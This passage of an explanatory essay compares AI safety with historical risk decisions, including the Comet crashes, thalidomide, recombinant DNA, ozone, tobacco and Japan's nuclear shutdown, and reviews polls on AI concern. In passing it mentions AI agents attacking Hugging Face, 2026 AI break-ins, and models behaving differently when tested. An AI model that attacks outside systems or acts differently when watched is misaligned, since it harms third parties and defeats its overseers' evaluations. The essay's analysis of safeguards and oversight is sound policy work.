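AI researchers can repeat a failure more easily than the Comet investigators, who had to search the seabed for wreckage. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and record every activation, as Anthropic did when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident. But a language model, unlike aluminium, may behave differently when it is being tested. Amodei also worries that training a model on the same checks that developers later use to examine it could make those checks misleading, much as De Havilland's test was.

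The machines in these histories also changed slowly. The engine on western steamboats had matured by the end of the 1830s, so an improvement in pumps or gauges stayed useful for decades. What Hall's team learned from one Comet applied to the others of the same design. Frontier models change within months, so a finding about one model can come too late for the next, as OpenAI's explanation of the goblins did. Some findings, such as the persona features, carry over, but developers have to check this each time.

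Fault trees are harder to apply to a neural network than to a reactor. An engineer can look up how often a certain kind of valve sticks, but nobody has such records for the parts of a language model, or even an agreed list of its parts. The safeguards around the model are easier to analyze. A company can measure how often a monitor misses an attack, how often containment fails and how long staff take to respond to an alert. It can also look for a single cause that would defeat all three safeguards. This analysis could show which safeguard to repair first, though it would not give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe.

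Time may be harder to get than data. After the Naples accident, airlines did not fly Comets commercially for four years, and the Comet that returned to service had been redesigned. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A short pause can be enough if the cause is simple. But BOAC's first pause lasted ten weeks and allowed dozens of sensible modifications, and none of them fixed the windows.

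Steamboat owners, airlines and nuclear regulators all learned from accidents that society survived. The AI break-ins of 2026 were also survivable, and the companies involved changed their practices afterwards. People who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that the worst failure would leave a chance to learn. Reactor engineers faced a milder version of this problem, and they still learned a great deal from an accident that the plant's other defences kept small. The same approach could work for AI if serious problems appear first in weaker systems and the more dangerous problems that come later resemble them, but nobody knows whether they will.

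Investigators also need access. Those at Farnborough had the wreckage, a complete aircraft to test to destruction and the manufacturer's help. Their findings were public, so Boeing could read exactly why its competitor's windows had cracked. METR has access to Anthropic only because the company allows it, and Anthropic withheld from its rivals some of the evidence that METR saw.

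## When did societies act before the science was settled?

Boiler inspectors and aircraft designers learned mostly from machines that had already killed people. In other cases, people restricted a product or an experiment when they could only guess at its danger, or did little after the evidence of danger had become strong. Five well-known cases are old enough that we can compare what people knew when they decided with what scientists later found.

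### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Doctors soon noticed that it also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked there for a month. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Merrell regarded approval as a formality. But much of its evidence was anecdotal. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist,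 noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, although every substance is lethal at some dose.

Kelsey rejected the application four times for lack of data. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes their symptoms as tingling in the feet and then the hands, and cramps at night. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had known of such reports and withheld them. "The burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant," she wrote to the company in May. She also asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. She had no evidence that it would, but her wartime research on malaria drugs had taught her that a drug can affect a fetus differently from an adult.

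Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to clusters of rare and severe birth defects. Worldwide, roughly 8,000 babies had missing or malformed limbs, and another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died in the womb. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. Ten came from pills that Merrell had handed out to 1,267 doctors in a supposed trial, which the law then allowed.

Kelsey's decision was right, although she did not know what the drug would do. She would have had the same reason to refuse a harmless drug with an equally poor application. Delaying a harmless sedative would have hurt patients little, because doctors could prescribe others.

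### Managing a risk without knowing its mechanism

In October 1962 Congress passed a drug bill that had been stuck for years. It ended approval by default, so a company needed the FDA's agreement before selling a new drug. It also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Before that, a company doctor might give samples to a local physician and ask how patients did. A former chief counsel of the FDA, quoted in Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, recalled that the typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

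Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was a good sedative. Other parts of the reform dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Companies now had to show the FDA their laboratory results before trying a drug on people, and researchers had to get patients' informed consent.

A controlled trial compares people who take a drug with similar people who don't. Ideally the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that age, diet, genes and unknown causes of illness are spread about evenly between the groups. If many more people fall ill in the group taking the drug, the researchers can conclude that the drug is probably responsible without knowing how it causes the illness.

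They do need enough people. If a drug harms a fraction p of those who take it, the chance that n people take it without a single case of harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Researchers need to study only 14 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in five, but about 3,000 if the harm affects one in 1,000. If the harm is a common illness, they need even larger groups, because they have to distinguish the extra cases from those that would have happened anyway.

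Trials also need the right participants. Thalidomide damages limbs only if the mother takes it during a period of about two weeks early in pregnancy, so a trial on 10,000 men with insomnia would have found no birth defects. Nobody would run such a trial on pregnant women today, so developers look for this kind of harm in animals first. But thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, as *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out. It does in rabbits and monkeys, though in 1960 nobody could have known which animal to choose. The article calls the 1962 law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames it for locking in animal tests as a standard. This criticism has some force against relying on mice, but much less against controlled trials.

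Knowing the mechanism would have helped with that choice. In 2010 researchers in Japan identified thalidomide's target, a protein called cereblon. Later work showed that the drug makes cereblon mark another protein for destruction, one that embryos need to form limbs, and that this doesn't happen in mice.

In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and women who might become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The United States managed the risk of birth defects this way for twelve years before researchers identified the drug's target, because it was enough to know who was in danger and when.

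The thalidomide case is a good reason to doubt that AI safety has to wait for interpretability. A developer could in principle restrict a model as tightly as the FDA restricted thalidomide, based on evaluations alone. But language models are harder to test than drugs, because a model can detect that it is being tested and may behave differently, and because AI developers have a less clear idea of which harms to count than drug regulators, who know roughly what to look for.

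The drug rules also had drawbacks. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the FDA weighed the danger of approving unsafe drugs against the danger of delaying life-saving ones, and chose to focus on checks before drugs reached the market. The trials were expensive, and companies lost interest in drugs for rare diseases. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, though. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By the end of 1971, Junod writes, dozens of manufacturers had asked for a hearing to keep such drugs on sale, and the FDA had not found one whose data justified a hearing.

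### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. A colleague worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

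In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists knew of no one who had fallen ill, and said the danger was a matter of judgement. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause, although no law required it.

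About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. As a biological precaution, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. They also thought that a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

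The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the bacteria were as dangerous as feared. Volunteers who swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* got rid of it within days. In 1979 researchers reported that mice exposed to bacteria carrying all the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, did not catch the virus.

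The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and kept loosening them over the next few years, until most experiments with the standard strain needed no special approval. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon came to think it was a mistake.

The good safety record alone doesn't show that Watson was right, since the precautions may have contributed to it. The experiments on mice and volunteers are better evidence that the original danger was small, and so is the lack of any disaster after the rules loosened and the number of laboratories grew. But Watson couldn't have known this before the experiments. The strict pause lasted seven months, and companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria by 1982, so the delay can't have held the field back for long.

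The organisers of Asilomar set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Nearly everyone who decided how much risk was acceptable belonged to the profession that wanted to do the work.

### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use at home. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Then two reactions follow:

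Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine. The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Laboratory measurements supported the steps of a detailed mechanism by which CFCs could reduce the ozone layer, but nobody had observed this happening. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans anyway. Manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps, which were often cheaper, and many customers had already switched to these alternatives. The ban did not cover refrigerators, where CFCs had no equally good alternative.

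Then the case for doing more seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1976 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised its estimate to about 16% in 1979, but by 1984 it had lowered it to between 2% and 4%. Someone following the latest evidence would have worried less about ozone in 1984 than in 1979.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others thought winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that the sun's activity had changed the chemistry.

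Governments were already negotiating, and on 16 September 1987 representatives of 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. On the same day a research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile. It measured a sharp drop in ozone where ClO, the product of the first reaction, rose, and this convinced most scientists that chlorine was the cause. Chlorine's effect depended on reactions on the surface of thin polar clouds, and Molina and Rowland had not included those reactions in 1974.

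Halving the use of CFCs would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating. But the protocol required a scientific review at least every four years and let the parties tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s. Many of the replacement gases warm the climate, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well.

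### Tobacco

By the 1950s the evidence against cigarettes was far stronger than the evidence against CFCs would be in 1978. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men in British hospitals who had lung cancer with 649 similar patients who did not. Two of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Larger studies then followed healthy people for years and found that smokers died of lung cancer much more often than non-smokers.

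Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so a critic could still suggest that some hidden trait, perhaps a gene, made people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher did. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what this would require. Suppose that smoking itself is harmless, that a fraction p₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, and that smokers get lung cancer R times as often. Then

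R ≤ p₁ / p₀

For a hidden trait to explain why smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found a trait that came close. Doctors had been warning smokers for decades before researchers showed, in 1996, how a chemical in tobacco smoke damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the same points where lung cancers have mutations.

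The tobacco companies responded by calling for more research. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers that denied there was proof and promised to pay for studies. One of them described the strategy in a 1969 internal document: "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and warnings appeared on American packets in 1966, about 15 years after the first large studies. The FDA did not get the power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

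*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the same "Deny and Delay Playbook" in disputes over acid rain, ozone and climate change, and suggests that some calls for evidence about AI resemble it. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." This was a bad argument at the time because positive evidence already existed, though the sentence is reasonable on its own.

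It is hard to tell from the wording of a request for evidence whether it is sincere. In 1954 a vice president of Philip Morris said that the company would stop business tomorrow if it knew its product was harmful. In 1975 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop producing them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed people by damaging the ozone layer. DuPont fought regulation for years, but in 1988, after a large scientific review, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Philip Morris went on selling cigarettes. DuPont's managers expected to sell the replacement chemicals, while a cigarette company had nothing comparable to sell, so the different outcomes do not necessarily mean that DuPont's managers were more honest.

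### Japan without nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and several reactors melted down. The Japanese government ordered reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes to shut down. As public worry grew, it gradually suspended the others, and by May 2012 none was running. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity.

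The danger was real, unlike the one Berg had feared, but nobody knew how many other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses. After later reviews, regulators let some reactors restart once their owners had strengthened them, the first in August 2015. In 2024 they refused to let one at Tsuruga restart because they could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. The journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), has a milder title and drops this comparison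 from its abstract.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes only about 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use to higher prices, since regulated prices rose by just 5% to 6% a year. It attributes most of the rest to a government campaign. Each summer the government set regional targets for saving electricity, as high as 15% around Tokyo in 2011, and asked households to use fans or to set their air conditioning no lower than 28°C. In one survey in the Tokyo area, 71% of people said they had turned the temperature up.

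The targets depended largely on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, which let He and Tanaka compare how much deaths rose on very hot and very cold days in regions with high and low targets. Extreme temperatures killed more people where the target was higher, especially in summer. They estimate that the campaigns may have caused nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, about 0.6% of all deaths in Japan and too few to notice without statistics.

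The two teams disagree about when people died. Neidell and colleagues found that prices had no effect on deaths in hot weather, and He and Tanaka think this is probably because Neidell's team studied only prices. Both results depend on separating the effects of the policy from everything else that changed after an enormous earthquake, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. But neither team's results support the idea that turning the reactors off was harmless.

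The shutdown could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from the past one are also not quite the right comparison for these deaths. Officials attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, mostly to the strain of evacuation. If the figure of 7,710 is right, the shutdown and the campaign together would have had to prevent more than three accidents of that size every year to avoid more deaths than they caused.

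That calculation is stronger evidence against the electricity-saving campaign than against the shutdown. The government's mistake was to treat saving electricity as harmless. It could have closed the reactors and still told old people to keep cool, or kept the plants least exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis running while it checked the others.

### What the better decisions had in common

Acting early caused much less hardship when people had a substitute. They could do without one more sedative or use a pump instead of a spray can, but electricity on a very hot day is much harder to replace. The US ban on CFCs worked partly because it covered spray cans and exempted refrigerators until industry had a replacement refrigerant.

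Reversibility is usually an argument for precaution, because a government can lift a ban but can't remove CFCs from the atmosphere, where they stay for decades. But precautions and their effects also vary in how reversible they are. Berg's pause was easy to end, since the experiments were no harder to do in 1975 than in 1974. Japan could in principle restart its reactors, but four years after the accident none was operating under the new safety rules, and the deaths in the meantime could not be undone.

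A plausible mechanism turned out to be a poor guide to whether an alarm was true. Kelsey had no mechanism for birth defects and was right, while Berg had a sensible one and the danger was small. Molina and Rowland had the best mechanism, but it failed to predict the ozone hole. A mechanism does give researchers something to test, and the feeding experiments and the flight over Antarctica were possible because someone had said exactly how the harm would happen.

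Governments loosened the rules for recombinant DNA and tightened those for CFCs as evidence arrived. In both cases, the people who wrote the first rules expected them to be wrong in some way and arranged to review them. Kelsey's refusals were also open to revision, on a smaller scale, because Merrell could always come back with better data. Japan was less able to correct its energy-saving campaign because nobody was counting the deaths it might be causing.

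These conclusions depend a good deal on which cases are included. People remember Kelsey because thalidomide was dangerous. If an equally stubborn reviewer had held up a safe and useful drug for a year, there would have been no presidential award, and the deaths of patients waiting for the drug would have been hard to trace to the reviewer. Ozone and tobacco are also famous because the warnings were correct. Including the US swine flu programme of 1976 would make early action look worse. The government vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks against a pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. Leaded petrol would make waiting look worse, because a committee advising the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban in 1926 and asked for more study, and Americans breathed the lead for another half a century.

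So the five cases can't show how often early warnings are right, or whether societies act too soon more often than too late. Answering those questions would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. The advice to plan for revision has stronger support, because such planning helped both when people overestimated the danger and when they underestimated it.

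## What does public concern achieve?

Alarm over thalidomide helped get a stalled drug bill through Congress in 1962. Worry about AI is widespread too, but what it can achieve depends on what worries people and how much the issue matters to them.

### What people worry about

In June 2026 the polling organisation Pew asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, according to its full list of questions and answers (Pew Research Center, 2026). But with the new wording, the figure was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023, so the change doesn't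 explain the rise. Most of the rise came in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the overall figure has hardly moved, although among adults under 30 it has gone from 42% to 55%.

Pew finished this survey before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Later polls used different questions, so they can't show how much the attack changed public opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held this view in late September.

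Many Americans fear that AI could cause human extinction, but how many depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The results are closer than they look, because only 38% in the Quinnipiac poll were "very" concerned. More people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

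Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% support more regulation, up six points from December 2025. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 47% chose slowing it and 30% chose stopping it until the systems' safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

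However, people give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll. Navigator's respondents still ranked AI below inflation and the economy, and politicians can safely disappoint voters on an issue that won't decide their vote.

AI researchers are much more optimistic than the public, but they worry about many of the same things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI to take a survey in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited, so the respondents may not be typical. They compared the responses with British surveys of the public from the year before.

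| | AI researchers worldwide | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

When choosing harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their biggest worry in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), while 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of AI.

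That 3% may leave out researchers who take extinction seriously. Another 4% named alignment and control, which many people who fear extinction would count as the same problem. A researcher can also think extinction is a serious possibility but worry more about a more immediate risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such questions treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

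### Dread and unfamiliarity

How much the public worries about a hazard often doesn't match how many people it kills. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on such things as whether people face them voluntarily, whether anyone can control them and how soon the harm appears. Many of the ratings were correlated, so two scores could summarise most of them. One score, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The other, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. The more dread a hazard inspires, the more strictly people want the government to regulate it.

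Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings were close to estimates of yearly deaths, ranked it 20th.

AI probably scores high on both too. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in an interview that people choose to go on the internet but may not know when they are dealing with AI. When Pew asked about the internet in 1999, 62% of people liked having access to so much information. Yam also noticed that many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked about AI's risks, so films may have taught them to dread AI before they had used it.

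Dread of a hazard can be reasonable, because it can reflect features of the risk that average deaths leave out. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both kill 1,000 people a year on average, but the second could wreck a whole society at once. The average also doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to it.

### Does knowing more make people worry less?

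Scientists and officials often attribute public mistrust to ignorance, an explanation that O'Donovan and colleagues call flawed. Nick Allum and colleagues tested it in 2008 by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitudes. The link varied little between countries but more between technologies.

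Knowledge can even increase disagreement. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of 1,540 American adults and asked how serious a risk climate change was. The people with the highest scores disagreed most, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with more worry among people with egalitarian values and less worry among people who valued hierarchy and individualism. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but may lose that person friends, and people who reason well are better at defending what their group already believes.

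According to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints a Pew analysis, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited from 2021, but by June 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In the polls of autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. These questions differ from Pew's, so the gap may not be new. If AI becomes a party issue, well-supported research results may persuade only people already inclined to believe them.

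### The case against relying on concern

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a worry can grow without new evidence. They called the process an availability cascade, because people think a danger is more likely when examples come easily to mind. Someone describes a danger, journalists repeat the story, and the example becomes easier to recall, so more people talk about it. Some believe the claim because so many others seem to, and doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists or companies that would benefit can start the process on purpose.

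An invented example shows how much information a cascade can waste. Suppose that 101 people each have some evidence about whether a product is dangerous, and that each person's evidence points the right way 60% of the time. If they all reported their own evidence, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they speak in turn, and the first two agree. The third person can reasonably go along with them whatever the third piece of evidence suggests, and so can everyone after that. The first two are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so the share of these cascades that are wrong is

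0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.31

In nearly a third of such cases, 101 people would agree on something false, and their agreement would rest on the evidence of two.

Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. Hundreds of families moved away in the late 1970s, and in 1980 Congress created a large programme to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm was weak and that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere, though other scholars dispute their reading of the evidence.

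Fear can also make people ignore probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of loss was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, people would pay $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and $10 when it was 99%. A voter who thinks about AI this way would want about the same response to a tiny chance of catastrophe as to a large one.

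*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can set off large public reactions. It argues that a hazard interacts with people's psychology, social institutions and culture, and that this can strengthen or weaken their reaction. A weak reaction therefore doesn't show that a risk is small.

Opposition to data centres may be an example of misdirected concern about AI. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building more of them. In Georgia, opponents mainly cited the environment, life in the surrounding area, and the use of water and electricity, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). A town that refuses a data centre can protect itself from those problems. But the company can train the same model elsewhere, and a politician who stops a data centre can claim to have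 dealt with AI even though no model has become safer.

### The case for it

Researchers who discover a dangerous fault can't make anyone repair it. AISI can test a model before release only because the developer gives it access, and one of METR's reports had to leave out evidence that Anthropic redacted. A legislature can require access, fine a company for hiding an accident, protect employees who report one, and fund laboratories that don't depend on the industry. Politicians rarely take these steps against a wealthy industry's wishes when voters show no interest.

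When the public is indifferent to a danger, legislators listen mostly to the companies, whose lobbyists have their own reasons to play it down, rather than to neutral experts. Availability cascades, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, are a reason to distrust public alarm. But organised reassurance can be just as misleading, as the tobacco companies showed.

What public concern achieves also depends on what people ask for. Navigator found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside the government and the industry, to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who hold both views and want independent safety standards are asking for more evidence, from people with less to gain. This is a better use of public concern than Kuran and Sunstein's examples would suggest. However, someone still has to write the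 standards, and experts don't yet agree on which tests a model should have to pass.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics would prefer less concern about the most extreme risks. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called warnings of extinction "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss the harms AI was already doing. The editors' worry is reasonable if attention is limited, because focusing on extinction leaves people less time for problems like biased software or fake videos.

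Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was and how much it would matter.

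In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the increases were 0.25 for existential harm and 0.12 for immediate harms, but the increase for immediate harms was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

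One result in the second experiment suggested distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

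*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments to support the broader claim that one worry about AI generally strengthens another. The experiments can't establish that much, because they only measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. The critics are also worried about competition for budgets, newspaper space and legislators' time, which are all limited. For example, a minister who can introduce only one bill may have to choose between two problems even if the public worries about both.

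Another weakness of extinction warnings may be that people believe them but do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced a lasting movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Some of them work in campaigning and communications, and they wrote before the break-ins of 2026 gave people a more concrete reason to worry about losing control of AI.

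### What followed in AI from 2023

Expert warnings seem to have done more than public concern to prompt governments to found the first AI safety institutes in 2023, although public concern rose most that year. In March, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain had announced a £100 million taskforce in April, and in November turned it into the institute now called AISI. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

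AISI's subject matter supports this reading. The institute concentrated on the extreme risks from frontier models that the signatories feared. The British public worried more about disinformation, personal data and cybercrime, and of these only cybercrime became central to AISI's work. Public concern may still have made the spending easier to defend.

California's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI models in 2024. Polls suggested that most voters supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from technology companies and some AI researchers. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York adopted a similar law that December, to take effect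 in January 2027.

Popular support wasn't enough to get a law in 2024. The governor vetoed the bill, and a law passed later, after experts had given advice. But the experts were only asked because legislators had already sent the governor a bill. It is hard to say which group deserves more credit, and a researcher who looked only at the final text would probably give the experts too much.

Broad political pressure had a clearer effect in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill. State officials from both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians had opposed the restriction. Many of them cared more about children, consumers and copyright than about frontier models, but their success also protected the states' power to pass laws on frontier developers. This suggests that concern about present harms can help address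 more distant ones.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the debate over regulation intensified after the break-ins of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. But according to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so public anger at the disclosure can't have started it, though the news may have kept it going.

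The White House did much less than most people told pollsters they wanted. In late September President Trump and officials from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. In the Georgia poll a few weeks later, nearly seven in ten voters said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about half of Americans in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters who trust neither party have no obvious alternative to vote for, so politicians have less to fear from their concern.

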